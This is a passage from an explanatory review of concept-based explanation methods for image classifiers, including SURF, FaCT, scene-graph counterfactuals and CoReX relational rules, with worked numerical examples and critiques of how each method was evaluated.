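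Most earlier tests instead deleted concepts in order of importance and measured how much the network's performance fell. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept cleanly, since painting a region grey or setting a concept's amount to zero may leave traces of it or disturb other concepts. They also object that the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's reaction to it may mean little. The second objection applies equally to several of the masking tests on birds and retinas.

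Two earlier measures did use surrogates. One came with ICE, a factorization method that preceded CRAFT, and the other with ConceptSHAP, which searches for concepts sufficient to recover the network's outputs. Kumar and Ahuja tested all three measures on explanations of known quality. They made a perfect explanation by copying the network's last layer, so that each class had a single concept consisting of that class's weights. They then randomized the importances, and finally the concepts too.

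SURF's EMD was 0 for the perfect explanation and 0.862 with random importances. The ICE measure stayed at 0 in both cases because it ignores importances. ConceptSHAP's measure gave completely random explanations the best score, an EMD of 0.125, compared with 0.865 for the perfect ones. Its surrogate contains a small neural network with about a million adjustable numbers, which can learn to compensate for meaningless concepts.

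The result for ConceptSHAP is less certain than the one for ICE because training may have failed for the ConceptSHAP surrogate, whereas the flaw in the ICE measure doesn't depend on training. With perfect concepts, the surrogate agreed with the network's top class only 9% of the time, but a similar surrogate in an earlier version of Kumar and Ahuja's paper reached 96%.

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven discovery methods. The table gives results for six of them on photographs of objects in 101 classes, using five concepts per class and two standard networks, VGG11 and Inception-v3. CDISCO finds concepts with another kind of matrix decomposition, and MCD represents a concept by several directions instead of one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes features as a mixture of a few concepts from a long list.

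| Method | EMD, VGG11 | Same top class, VGG11 | EMD, Inception-v3 | Same top class, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.936 | 0.4% | 0.847 | 1.5% |
| ICE | 0.616 | 93.7% | 0.595 | 50.3% |
| CRAFT | 0.844 | 51.0% | 0.652 | 8.4% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.884 | 1.1% | 0.754 | 9.7% |
| MCD | 0.738 | 83.3% | 0.327 | 89.1% |
| sparse autoencoder | 0.567 | 62.4% | 0.226 | 72.0% |

Even the best method puts more than a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. On VGG11, the sum built from ICE's explanation nearly always has the same top class as the network but still misplaces 62% of the probability. Kumar and Ahuja therefore insist on comparing all classes, not just the top one.

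However, these numbers don't show that the methods found the wrong concepts. CRAFT's importance scores are shares of variance, and Fel and colleagues never proposed using them as weights in a sum. In the example above, the indices 0.9 and 0.1 rank the two concepts correctly, but 0.9M₁ + 0.1M₂ is not the class score.

The earlier version of the paper includes an experiment that separates the two problems. Kumar and Ahuja kept each method's concepts and fitted new importances to the network's output. CRAFT's EMD fell from 0.799 to 0.420, and ICE's from 0.977 to 0.308. Much of the failure therefore came from the importances, although a substantial error remained.

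Kumar and Ahuja justify the simple sum as what a reader has to calculate mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction. The criticism of how these methods present importance is justified, because a reader who treats "jeans, 0.9" as a contribution to the score will be misled. But most readers probably only look at which concepts rank highest, and the scale of the importances hardly matters for that.

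### Where in the picture a concept is

The earlier version also criticised explanations that show which concepts are present but not where they are. Most modern networks average their features over all positions just before the last layer. Kumar and Ahuja removed this averaging from a standard network, so its last layer had separate weights for each of 49 positions. They then let the surrogate weight positions too. CRAFT's EMD fell again, from 0.420 to 0.203, and its agreement with the network's top class rose from 74% to 90%. These results are for test pictures that they had not used to fit the weights, so the improvement isn't just due to having more weights to adjust.

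The published version drops this part. It examines ordinary networks after the averaging, where each photograph has only one list of features, and its surrogate no longer has weights for positions. The formula can still add up several positions, but a concept has the same weight at each one. The published results therefore support the criticism of importances and of earlier measures but provide no evidence about location.

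The change makes sense because position weights can't improve the surrogate once the network has averaged over positions. But the network may have used the arrangement of parts in its earlier layers, and a test of the last layer can't show whether the explanation leaves out this information.

Even the earlier experiment covered only positions in the frame, not relations between objects. A surrogate could learn that a wheel matters more near the bottom of a picture, but it could not represent that the wheel is attached to a car.

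### FaCT: concepts that the network calculates with

A surrogate is necessary because the network itself never uses the discovered concepts. In FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues build them into the calculation. The method combines a sparse autoencoder with a special kind of layer, called B-cos, whose output can be divided exactly among its inputs. For a single unit of such a layer,

output = |cos(w, x)|^(B−1) × (ŵ · x)

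Here x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, ŵ is w scaled to length 1, and cos(w, x) measures how closely x and w point in the same direction. The constant B sets how strongly this match affects the output. If ŵ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (3, 4), the directions match perfectly, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, with 1.8 from the first input and 3.2 from the second. Because the layers have no added constants, the output can be split among the inputs in the same way through any number of layers.

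At a chosen layer, the sparse autoencoder replaces the features at each position with a mixture of usually 16 or 32 concepts, from a list of 8,192 or 16,384. The rest of the network receives only this mixture, so the original features can't influence the class by another route. Two sums then hold exactly:

class score = sum of the concepts' contributions

concept strength = sum of the pixels' contributions

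A user can start from a class score, find the concepts that produced it, and see which pixels produced each concept. In one picture, an early-layer concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus". Because all classes share the same concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could show that concepts such as "ball" and "jerseys" had raised the scores for both basketball and volleyball when the model mistook a basketball picture for volleyball.

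Removing a concept can lower the score by a different amount than the concept contributed. If the second input in the example above becomes 0, the cosine drops to 0.6. With B = 2, the output is then 0.6 × 1.8 = 1.08, a fall of 3.92, although the second input contributed only 3.2. The contributions correctly describe the calculation for this picture, but they don't show how the score would change if a concept were absent.

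Adding the concepts lowered the B-cos network's accuracy by less than 3 percentage points on ImageNet and less than 1 point on the CUB birds. Processing 50,000 pictures took 104 seconds without the concepts and at most 112 with them.

To test whether a concept responds to similar things in different pictures, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use features from DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. For each picture, they average DINOv2's features over the area where the concept's heatmap is strong. The concept's consistency is the average similarity of these averaged features across pairs of pictures, with more weight given to pictures that contain more of the concept. They then subtract the consistency of random areas, which is already 0.40 when all the pictures belong to one class but almost 0 when they come from all classes. Otherwise, methods that find separate concepts for each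 class would have an unfair advantage.

On this scale, FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for individual features of an ordinary B-cos network. The score measures similarity as DINOv2 represents it, which may differ from what people notice, but it agreed reasonably well with human ratings. In one study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable sets of ten pictures were, from 1 to 5. Ratings correlated positively with the consistency scores for every participant, and the correlation was at least moderate for 33 of them.

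The volunteers also found FaCT's concepts much easier to interpret than single features. Heatmaps helped most for early-layer concepts, with an average gain of about half a point. The corresponding figure includes only concepts that had scored 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and each version had only about four raters. Concepts selected for low ratings tend to score higher when rated again anyway, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

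Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that a few of FaCT's concepts were active in every picture, and they suspect that these concepts represent average features. Removing them from an early layer sharply reduced accuracy. An explanation has to include their contributions to account for the whole score, but they don't show what distinguishes this picture from others.

FaCT doesn't solve the naming problem either. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tried naming its concepts with CLIP-Dissect, which compares a concept's activity with CLIP's scores for common English words. For the six concepts in the basketball picture, they chose the best of the top three suggestions for each and got "balls", "jerseys", "rugby", "flexible", "volleyball" and "basketball". They describe the "rugby" concept as a person in a sports shirt and the "flexible" concept as limbs. An explanation that listed "rugby" would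 still have exact sums, but it would name something that isn't in the picture.

### Why an exact explanation can have the wrong names

None of these calculations uses the concepts' names. Swapping the names "jeans" and "tree trunk" in a chain saw explanation would not change the surrogate's output, the contributions or the consistency scores. So a test that compares an explanation's numbers with the network's output cannot detect a wrong name.

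Such a test may even favour concepts that describe very little of the picture. The perfect explanation in Kumar and Ahuja's check had one concept per class, copied from the network's last layer. For a goldfinch, it amounts to "this looks like a goldfinch to the network". It reproduces every score, but a reader learns nothing from it about the bird's belly or wings.

Different sets of concepts can also reproduce the same features. The three chain saw crops have a second exact factorization, with the concept vectors (4, 3, 3) and (2, 6, 3). In it, the first crop contains 1 unit of the first concept and none of the second, and the third crop contains 1/3 of a unit of each. Since the features are identical, so is the network's output. The crops with the largest amount of each concept are the same as before, so a person would again name the concepts "jeans" and "tree trunk". But according to the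 new explanation, the first crop contains no tree trunk, although some bark is visible in it.

Even with only one possible factorization, the patches may share a property that nobody thought to name. The "jeans" concept might respond to any folded blue cloth. If people with chain saws usually wear jeans, the strongest patches will all show jeans, and nobody could tell from them that the concept is broader. A photograph of a chain saw on a crumpled blue tarpaulin would then score high on "jeans". The explanation would correctly report how much the blue folds contributed, but its label would wrongly suggest that the photograph shows jeans.

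A heatmap on the classified photograph would reveal this mistake, because it would highlight the tarpaulin. It would not help with a photograph of a person wearing jeans, because the name would fit the picture and the reader would wrongly conclude that the network had recognised a garment.

Distinguishing "jeans" from "folded blue cloth" requires pictures that have one property without the other, such as black jeans and blue tarpaulins. Somebody has to collect these pictures and record what they show, which brings back some of the labelling that discovery methods were meant to avoid.

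## Street scenes described as sets of objects or as graphs

A list of concepts leaves out the relations between them, even when the concepts are named correctly. One photograph might show a man riding a bicycle and another a man standing beside a bicycle, but as sets of objects both are {man, bicycle}.

No method that works only from the set can tell the two apart. If S(x) is the set for image x, and E is any rule that turns sets into explanations, then

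S(x) = S(y) implies E(S(x)) = E(S(y))

Many methods also use the classifier's output, so the two photographs can get different explanations if the classifier labels one "driver" and the other "pedestrian". But neither explanation can include riding, because the set doesn't contain it.

A set also lists each kind of object only once, so {man, bicycle} describes both a street with one cyclist and a street with ten. Adding counts solves only part of the problem, because "ten men, ten bicycles" fits both a picture in which all ten men are riding and one in which nine ride and the tenth pushes his bicycle.

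*Graph Edits for Counterfactual Explanations* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a person in front of a parked car, which is safe, with a person in front of moving cars on a highway, which is not. A list of objects could distinguish these two pictures by the word "highway". It would not distinguish two pictures of the same street, car and person if the person were on the pavement in one and in the car's path in the other.

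### Finding the nearest counterfactual

The same research group, at the National Technical University of Athens, has developed a series of methods that explain a classification by the changes in concepts that would lead to another class. Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, proposed the basic idea. The methods need a collection of photographs with descriptions of their content, and they work in three steps:

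1. Run the classifier on every photograph in the collection.
2. For the photograph to be explained, find the one with the most similar description among those that the classifier puts in another class.
3. List the edits that turn the first description into the second. This list is the explanation.

In an example from *Choose your Data Wisely* (Dervakos, Thomas and colleagues, 2023), a classifier labels an animal in a forest "wild animal" and an animal in a bedroom "domestic animal". The explanation is the edit that replaces "forest" with "bedroom".

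Similarity depends on the cost assigned to each edit. Dervakos and colleagues take these costs from a hierarchy of concepts, such as WordNet, a database that arranges English words from specific to general. The cost of replacing one concept with another is the number of steps between them in the hierarchy. If cats and dogs are mammals, ants are insects, and mammals and insects are animals, then changing "cat" to "mammal" has a cost of 1, "cat" to "dog" 2, and "cat" to "ant" 4. The cost of adding or deleting a concept is the number of steps from it to the top of the hierarchy. Users can also rule out an edit, such as changing a person from old to young, by giving it an infinite cost.

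The descriptions can have three levels of detail. A set of concepts lists the kinds of things in the picture. A set of sets has one set for each object, containing the object's name and its attributes or its relations to other things. A scene graph links the objects with labelled arrows.

| Level | Man beside a bicycle | Man riding a bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| set of concepts | {man, bicycle} | {man, bicycle} |
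| set of sets | {man, beside bicycle}, {bicycle} | {man, riding bicycle}, {bicycle} |
| scene graph | man → beside → bicycle | man → riding → bicycle |

### The same photograph at three levels

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a man beside a bicycle "pedestrian" and labels two photographs in the collection "driver". One shows a man riding a bicycle. The other shows a man beside a motorbike, so its label is wrong.

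In a small invented hierarchy, "bicycle" and "motorbike" are both wheeled vehicles, so replacing one with the other takes 2 steps through the hierarchy. "Riding" is directly below the top, while "beside" is a kind of "near", which is directly below the top. Replacing "beside" with "riding" therefore takes 3 steps. Changing a combined label such as "beside bicycle" takes as many steps as changing its parts separately.

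| Level | Cost to reach "man riding bicycle" | Cost to reach "man beside motorbike" | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| set of concepts | 0 | 2 | man riding bicycle |
| set of sets | 3 | 4 | man riding bicycle |
| scene graph | 3 | 2 | man beside motorbike |

With plain sets, the nearest counterfactual requires no edits, so the explanation is empty, even though the classifier gives the two photographs different labels. With sets of sets, the explanation is to replace "beside" with "riding". With graphs, it is to replace "bicycle" with "motorbike".

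The answer changes between the last two levels because a set of sets counts the motorbike twice, once in its own label and once in the man's, while the graph contains it only once. The graph's answer isn't necessarily more useful, since it also depends on how many steps each change counts as. If "riding" and "beside" were only one step apart, the man riding the bicycle would be nearest in the graph too.

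Sets and graphs differ more when objects repeat. A set of sets gives one cyclist and ten separate cyclists the same description, {man, riding bicycle} and {bicycle}, so the edit distance between them is 0. In a graph, each extra cyclist requires a new man, a new bicycle and a new "riding" arrow. If "man" is two steps from the top of the hierarchy, like "bicycle", each cyclist adds 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 to the distance, and nine more add 45. In *Structure Your Data*, Dimitriou, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) use this problem as one of their main arguments for graphs.

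They also describe a person on a motorbike inside a shop, with another motorbike on the road outside. The graph suggests a dealership where a customer is trying out a motorbike. The set of sets contains {person, riding motorbike}, {motorbike, in shop} and {motorbike, on road}, and it would be the same if the person were riding the motorbike on the road. In the graph, the "riding" arrow would then point to the other motorbike.

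### Why graphs are expensive to compare

The graph edit distance is the lowest total cost of turning one graph into another:

GED(G₁, G₂) = min Σ c(e)

Here c(e) is the cost of edit e. The sum covers all edits in one sequence that turns G₁ into G₂, and the minimum is over all such sequences. An edit can add, delete or replace an object or a relation.

Graphs are hard to compare because each object in one must be matched to an object in the other. Two graphs with ten objects each can be matched in 3,628,800 ways, and two with 15 objects each in about 1.3 trillion. Algorithms can skip many of these, but the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast for all large graphs. Plain sets are much easier to match because each pair of objects can be scored separately, while in a graph the score also depends on the other pairs, since the relations between objects must match too. Comparing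 every pair of photographs in a collection of 500 requires matching 124,750 pairs of graphs.

Dimitriou and colleagues therefore train a graph neural network, which turns each graph into an embedding, so that similar graphs get similar embeddings. Each object starts with a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its name. The network adds the numbers of the objects connected to it and averages the results over all objects:

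h = (1/n) Σ (uᵢ + Σ uⱼ)

Here n is the number of objects, uᵢ is the list of numbers for object i, and the inner sum covers the objects connected to object i. During training, the network learns to make the distance between two embeddings match the edit distance between their graphs. To explain a photograph, the method finds the graph from another class whose embedding is most similar to the photograph's. It then computes the edit distance only for that pair of graphs, which gives the list of edits.

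However, this formula has no term for the name of a relation. If "man" is (1, 0) and "bicycle" is (0, 1), the embedding of a man beside a bicycle is

½ × [(1, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1) + (1, 0)] = (1, 1)

A man riding a bicycle gets (1, 1) too. In the example above, the two embeddings are identical, so a network that follows this formula would choose the man riding the bicycle, even though the man beside the motorbike has the lower edit distance. Ten separate cyclists would also get (1, 1), because the formula takes an average. The final list of edits can still include the relation or the number of cyclists, but neither can affect which photograph the network chooses.

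The time savings are also modest at first. For the bird photographs, training the network took 9.1 hours, compared with 12.8 hours to compute all the edit distances. Training took this long because it requires the edit distances for more than half of the pairs. On two collections of everyday scenes, the saving was about 14%. Once the network is trained, finding a counterfactual takes a fraction of a second.

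Graph autoencoders learn embeddings by reconstructing the graphs, so they can be trained without edit distances. In their comparative study, Dimitriou and colleagues found that this makes them less accurate. On scenes with many relations, the best autoencoder retrieved the same photograph as the edit distance 10.6% of the time, compared with 24.8% for the best network trained on edit distances.

### Results on birds and everyday scenes

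In *Structure Your Data*, Dimitriou and colleagues tested their network on 422 graphs of CUB birds, which connect each bird to its parts and each part to its colour, shape and other attributes. They also tested it on two sets of 500 graphs from Visual Genome, a collection of everyday photographs whose objects and relations people labelled by hand. They chose one of these sets for its many relations and the other at random. For comparison, they used the method of Dervakos and colleagues, but without relations.

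| Collection | Description | Same choice as edit distance | Average number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | concepts only | 2% | 11.73 |
| CUB birds | graph | 19% | 10.50 |
| Scenes with many relations | concepts only | 25% | 12.20 |
| Scenes with many relations | graph | 25% | 12.11 |
| Random scenes | concepts only | 20% | 19.67 |
| Random scenes | graph | 21% | 19.72 |

The graphs help with birds. Without them, the method sometimes chose a photograph with extra birds, or one that showed only part of the bird. The average edit distance to the chosen photograph was 20% lower with graphs. The bird graphs contain no relations like "riding", so this improvement shows the value of counting objects and linking attributes to the right part.

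For everyday scenes, where such relations do occur, the two methods performed almost equally well. They chose the same photograph in 75% of cases for the scenes with many relations and in 73% for the random scenes. When they disagreed, the graph network's choice had an edit distance only 3% to 5% lower.

The graph network agreed with the set method about three times as often as it agreed with the edit distance it had learned to imitate. One interpretation is that plain sets are usually good enough for everyday scenes, but the same result would be expected if the network's embeddings ignore the names of relations. In that case, the agreement is weak evidence about whether relations matter. The edit distances used as the standard are also approximate, because Dimitriou and colleagues computed them with a faster algorithm that doesn't always find the minimum distance.

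The researchers also asked 33 students aged 19 to 25, who knew nothing about bird species, to choose the better of two counterfactuals for a bird photograph. The students preferred the graph method's choice 49% of the time and the concept-only choice 19% of the time, and had no preference in the remaining cases. The difference was statistically significant, but each student could judge as many photographs as they liked, so a few active students may have had a large influence on the result.

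In a second experiment, the students learned to distinguish two bird species. Those who studied photographs, graphs and edits classified 93.9% of new photographs correctly, and those who saw only the graphs and edits reached 89.3%. An older method that highlights regions of the photographs had achieved 82.1% in a separate study with other participants. The result shows that people can learn the differences between two species from graphs. The students only had to name the right species, so the experiment didn't test whether the classifier used those differences.

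### When a set is enough

*U-CECE* (Dimitriou, Chaidos and colleagues, 2026) combines all three levels in one system. Depending on their data and available computing power, users can choose plain sets for broad explanations, sets of sets for simple interactions or graphs for the full structure. For graphs, they can choose between a network trained on edit distances, which is more precise, and an autoencoder, which handles large collections better.

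Dimitriou and colleagues tested the system on CUB and Visual Genome, with both people and vision-language models as judges. The graph networks found counterfactuals equivalent in meaning to those with the lowest edit distance, and the judges often preferred the networks' counterfactuals. Missing the photograph with the lowest edit distance may therefore matter less than it seemed from the low percentages in the earlier study. The judges' preferences also cast doubt on edit distance as the standard for a good explanation.

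Several of the earlier results show when a simpler description is enough. Dervakos and colleagues explained a classifier of places and found a bedroom whose nearest counterfactual differed only by a child. The classifier had labelled the image with the child "playhouse". In another case, adding a cat changed "bedroom" to "veterinarian's office". A set of objects can express both changes because they concern what is in the room. Dimitriou and colleagues used graphs to explain a classifier that diagnosed COVID-19 from cough recordings, and found nothing that the simpler method had missed. The descriptions were mostly lists of symptoms and contained few relations that a set would omit.

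If two photographs in the collection have the same description but the classifier gives them different labels, the description is too simple, and something it omits must have affected the classification. This could be a relation between objects, the lighting or the camera angle. A more detailed description that distinguishes the two photographs is worth trying, although it may still omit the feature that led to the different labels.

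### Whether the classifier used the relation

*U-CECE* describes graphs as more faithful than sets. Graphs are more faithful to the image if they are correct, but they come from human annotators or a separate model, not from the classifier.

Dervakos and colleagues found that the relations annotated in Visual Genome were sparse and inconsistent, with some recorded for one photograph but missing from similar ones. If an annotator recorded "riding" for one cyclist and forgot it for another, the explanation may involve adding "riding" to a picture of someone who is already riding.

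Dervakos and colleagues therefore used a model that generates scene graphs when they tested whether their method can detect relations. They collected 190 web photographs of people riding bicycles or motorbikes and 69 of people near parked ones, and sorted them into "driver" and "pedestrian" by hand. To summarise the edits that led from one class to the other, they computed the importance of each concept or relation:

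importance = (times added − times removed) / number of explanations

The most common addition by far was riding a wheeled vehicle, followed by wearing a helmet. Dimitriou and colleagues repeated the experiment with graphs and again found that relations such as "man on bike" distinguished the classes. They got similar results when they generated the graphs from captions. When they used objects alone, the edits included adding wheels, which makes little sense because both classes contain bicycles and motorbikes.

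The method found the right relation, but the researchers had classified the photographs themselves, by whether someone was riding. When a neural network does the classifying, nobody knows the right answer in advance.

The method can't show which feature a classifier detects, because it uses only the label the classifier gives each photograph. Suppose that every rider in a collection wears a helmet and nobody else does. One classifier might detect riding and another might detect helmets, but they would give every photograph the same label. Their explanations would therefore be identical, just as they are for two photographs described by the same set of objects.

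*SCENIR* (Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) recommends scene graphs for finding similar images because other methods are often biased by superficial features such as colour. Ignoring colour is a disadvantage when explaining a classifier, though, because the classifier may have relied on the colour of the road. An explanation based on a graph that leaves out colour would then attribute the decision to something else.

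Dervakos and colleagues claim that their explanations are guaranteed to be valid because the edits always lead to a real photograph in the other class. But they acknowledge that they can't know how the classifier would label the original photograph if it were edited this way, because they can't change its pixels. The guarantee applies to the other photograph, which also differs from the original in ways the description leaves out.

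### Editing the photograph

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap by carrying out the edits. It uses one model to locate the object and another to repaint that part of the picture, then runs the classifier again. It repeats this until the label changes or no edits remain.

On random Visual Genome scenes, about 2.5 edits were enough to change the answer of a standard network. The methods of Dervakos and Dimitriou listed about 12 changes to objects for the same network, so most of the listed changes were probably unnecessary. On street scenes labelled "stop" or "move", between 11% and 15% of attempts to change the answer of another network, DenseNet, failed even after all the edits had been made to match the description of a photograph in the other class.

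Like masking, repainting can damage a picture. In a study with volunteers, DenseNet's answer changed after an average of 5.2 edits, whereas people thought it should change after 2.2. Only 60% of the edited pictures looked right. In one scene, removing the car that blocked the road was enough to change the answer for people and for a vision-language model. DenseNet's answer changed only after six edits, which had also removed the pavement and a building. The network may have reacted to the damage rather than to the missing objects.

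Spanos and colleagues edit only objects and ignore the relations between them. If removing a car changes "stop" to "move", the classifier may have responded to a car blocking the lane, or to any car in the picture. Moving the car to the kerb would help distinguish these possibilities.

The same approach would work for the cyclist. An editor could take a photograph of a man riding a bicycle and move him beside it, leaving the rest of the scene unchanged. For a control picture, the editor would repaint the same area but keep the man on the bicycle, to measure the effect of the repainting. Suppose the probability of "driver" is 0.90 for the original, 0.85 for the control and 0.30 for the man beside the bicycle. Repainting then accounts for a drop of 0.05, and the new arrangement for a further 0.55. If the probability for the man beside the bicycle had been 0.85 instead, "riding" would still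 be a true description of the original photograph, but there would be no sign that the classifier used it.

Even a large drop wouldn't prove that the classifier detects the relation itself. A man riding a bicycle has bent legs and outstretched arms, and the classifier may recognise this posture instead. Another picture could test this by showing the man in the same posture on a bench, with the bicycle next to him. If the classifier still labels this picture "driver", it probably relies on the posture. In that case, an explanation that names "riding" would describe the original photograph correctly but give the wrong reason for its label.

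## Teapots and vases: relations between parts located in the classifier

The scene graphs of cyclists came from annotators or from a separate model, so they could contain relations that had no effect on the classifier. *Telling More with Concepts and Relations* (Finzel, Hilme and colleagues, 2024) instead takes the parts from the classifier's own features. Its method, CoReX, locates these parts in the photograph and works out their relative positions.

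The main example in the CoReX paper is a network that sorts photographs into teapots and vases. Both can have a handle, a spout and painted flowers, so a list of parts may not distinguish them. CoReX can add a relation between parts to the explanation, for example, that the photograph shows a teapot because the spout is to the right of the handle.

### How CoReX locates the parts

CoReX explains convolutional networks, whose layers consist of filters that each respond to one pattern wherever it appears in the picture. CoReX treats every filter in the last convolutional layer as a concept. VGG16, the network that classifies the teapots, has 512 filters in this layer.

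CoReX first measures how much each filter contributed to the "teapot" score. It starts from the score and distributes it backwards through the network. The share that a unit receives is its relevance:

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) × R_j

Here a_i is the activity of unit i, and w_ij is the weight of its connection to unit j in the next layer. Suppose unit j has a relevance of 0.9 and received inputs of 2 and 1 from two units. Those units then get relevances of 0.6 and 0.3.

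To locate a single concept, CoReX passes only the relevance of that concept's filter back to the pixels. It then draws a polygon around the most relevant pixels. Positive relevance means the concept counted in favour of "teapot", and negative relevance means it counted against.

CoReX drops concepts with little relevance and compares the polygons of the remaining concepts in pairs. It can record about two dozen relations, such as "right of", "touches", "within" and "close to". Each photograph becomes a list of facts, and a rule learner searches these lists for rules that separate the photographs the network classifies as teapots from those it classifies as vases.

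The filters are identified only by number. One learned rule is "teapot, if concept 27 is above concept 311". A person has to name the two concepts by looking at example regions, with the same risk of wrong names as in CRAFT.

### Deriving a rule from four images

The rule learner uses inductive logic programming, which Stephen Muggleton introduced in 1991. It needs a set of facts B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, and it searches for a set of rules H such that

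B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺

B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

The symbol ⊨ means "logically implies". Together, the facts and rules must imply that every positive example is a teapot, and must not imply that any negative example is one.

Take four imaginary images that all contain a spout, a handle and flowers. In the two vases, the spout is directly above the handle.

| Image | Network's answer | Spout right of handle | Spout above flowers |
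|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | teapot | yes | yes |
| 2 | teapot | yes | no |
| 3 | vase | no | yes |
| 4 | vase | no | no |

CoReX mainly uses a rule learner called Aleph. Aleph picks a positive example, say image 1, and writes the longest rule that fits it: an image shows a teapot if it has a spout, a handle and flowers, and the spout is right of the handle and above the flowers. This rule covers only image 1, so Aleph tries shorter versions. "It has a spout" would cover both vases, and "the spout is above the flowers" would cover image 3. "The spout is right of the handle" covers both teapots and neither vase, so Aleph keeps it:

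teapot(A) ← right_of(A, spout, handle)

The variable A stands for any image, so the rule also applies to images outside the table. Aleph then removes the examples that the rule covers and starts again with the rest, but here none are left.

If a fifth image showed a teapot facing left, the rule wouldn't cover it, so Aleph would add a second rule, "the spout is left of the handle". If it found no suitable rule, it could list the image as an exception. Finzel and colleagues point out that their example rule holds only for a subgroup, such as teapots that face right. The explanation therefore depends on which way a teapot faces, although the network may not distinguish between the two directions.

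### Swapping blocks: LIME and Aleph

An earlier method from the same group at the University of Bamberg did test whether the classifier responds to a relation. *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) combined Aleph with LIME, which hides random parts of a picture to find which parts matter most to the classifier. The paper illustrates the need for relations with two photographs, one of a house with three windows side by side and one of a tower with three windows one above another. A heatmap would highlight three windows in both.

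The two photographs are only an illustration. The experiments used generated pictures of coloured squares on a grid. LIME selected the most important squares in a picture, and the method then swapped two of them and ran the classifier again. If the classifier still gave the class a probability of at least 80%, the new picture became a positive example. Otherwise it became a negative one. After a swap for each relation, Aleph learned a rule from the results.

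The first network had learned to recognise pictures in which a green square is left of a blue one. For one such picture, the method produced three positive and four negative examples, and Aleph found exactly that relation. The second network recognised towers, each made of a blue square with a cyan and a green square stacked on it in either order. It classified 98.7% of the validation pictures correctly, but Aleph's rule required only that the cyan square be on top of another square. This rule was right for 9 of the 11 examples. When LIME selected one more square, the rule became "cyan is above blue". Both rules fit every tower, but they also fit many arrangements that aren't towers.

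Swapping changes only the arrangement of the squares, so a different answer shows that the classifier depends on the arrangement in some way. Swapping parts is harder in a photograph, because a spout and a handle have irregular outlines and would leave gaps. CoReX works on photographs but doesn't move any parts. It only records which relations occur in the pictures the network assigned to each class.

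### How well the rules agree with the network

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on four tasks. One used generated faces whose eyes, nose and mouth were either in their natural places or randomly swapped. The other three used photographs of people labelled female or male, ImageNet photographs of teapots and vases, and microscope images of healthy and cancerous colon tissue. The table shows the results for images from the networks' training data. "Agreement" is the share of images that the rules and the network classified the same way. F1 measures the network's own accuracy, with 1 as the best possible value.

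| Task | Network | Agreement | Concepts in rules | F1 without irrelevant concepts | F1 without rule concepts either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| natural or rearranged faces | VGG16 | 98.6% | 44 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| female or male | VGG16 | 100% | 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| teapot or vase | VGG16 | 99.7% | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cancerous or healthy tissue | ResNet50 | 100% | 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For the teapots, 99.7% agreement means the rules and the network disagreed on one of 331 photographs. But Finzel and colleagues apparently measured this on the same photographs Aleph had learned the rules from. They also report agreement of more than 99% for images that the networks hadn't seen in training. Aleph seems to have learned new rules from those images, though, because the rules that cover the most faces are different.

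Agreement on the images used for learning can be high by chance, because Aleph searches so many possible rules. For the teapots, 498 concepts passed the relevance threshold, which makes almost 124,000 pairs, each with about two dozen possible relations. If a relation has nothing to do with teapots and holds in 2% of all photographs, the chance that it holds in none of the 170 vases is 0.98¹⁷⁰, or about 3%. Out of 100,000 such relations, roughly 3,200 would exclude every vase, and each would cover about three teapots. Enough of these rules together could cover all the teapots, even though none of the relations has anything to do with teapots.

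Chance can't explain the broadest teapot rules in this way. One covers 97 of the 161 teapots, and another, which uses "right of", covers 52. These rules must reflect some real difference between the two classes. The rules for faces are narrower. The broadest covers only 44 of the 257 images that the network called natural faces, even though arrangement defines this class. Popper, another rule learner, agreed with the network on only 85% to 89% of the faces, compared with almost 100% in most of its other tests.

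The facts also contain part of the answer the rules are supposed to predict. The relevance of all the pixels adds up to the network's score for the class, so a photograph with a high "teapot" score will tend to have more concepts with positive relevance. The rules use this information; the full example rule, for instance, requires a spout and a handle that both have positive relevance. Agreement could be high for this reason alone, even if the position of the spout made no difference. Comparing these rules with ones that use the same concepts without relations would show how much the relations add, but Finzel and colleagues report no such comparison.

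### What masking and the bird experts show

The last two columns of the table come from a test in which Finzel and colleagues switched off filters in the network. They first removed the concepts below the relevance threshold, and then also those that appear in the rules. Removing the rule concepts ruined the network's accuracy on the faces but made no difference on the teapots.

The teapot network therefore doesn't need the ten concepts in its own explanation. Other filters probably respond to the same parts, since 488 relevant ones were still active. The result for faces is more impressive, but it came from removing 44 concepts, more than four times as many as in any other task. Removing 44 other relevant concepts might have done as much damage, but no control tested this.

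Finzel and colleagues conclude that the spatial arrangement of the concepts contributes to the network's performance. This test can't support that, because it removes concepts but doesn't move them. A network that only counted eyes, noses and mouths would also fail without its filters for eyes.

Four people with experience in identifying birds also ranked explanations of a bird classifier by usefulness. The options were heatmaps, verbal rules, a combination of both, and official species descriptions. They ranked the combination and the official descriptions above heatmaps or rules alone. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.70 for sparrows but only 0.18 for blackbirds. The combination contains everything in the heatmaps and the rules, so its higher rank is unsurprising. The ranking also doesn't measure whether the classifier used the relations.

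### A relation can be true without being used

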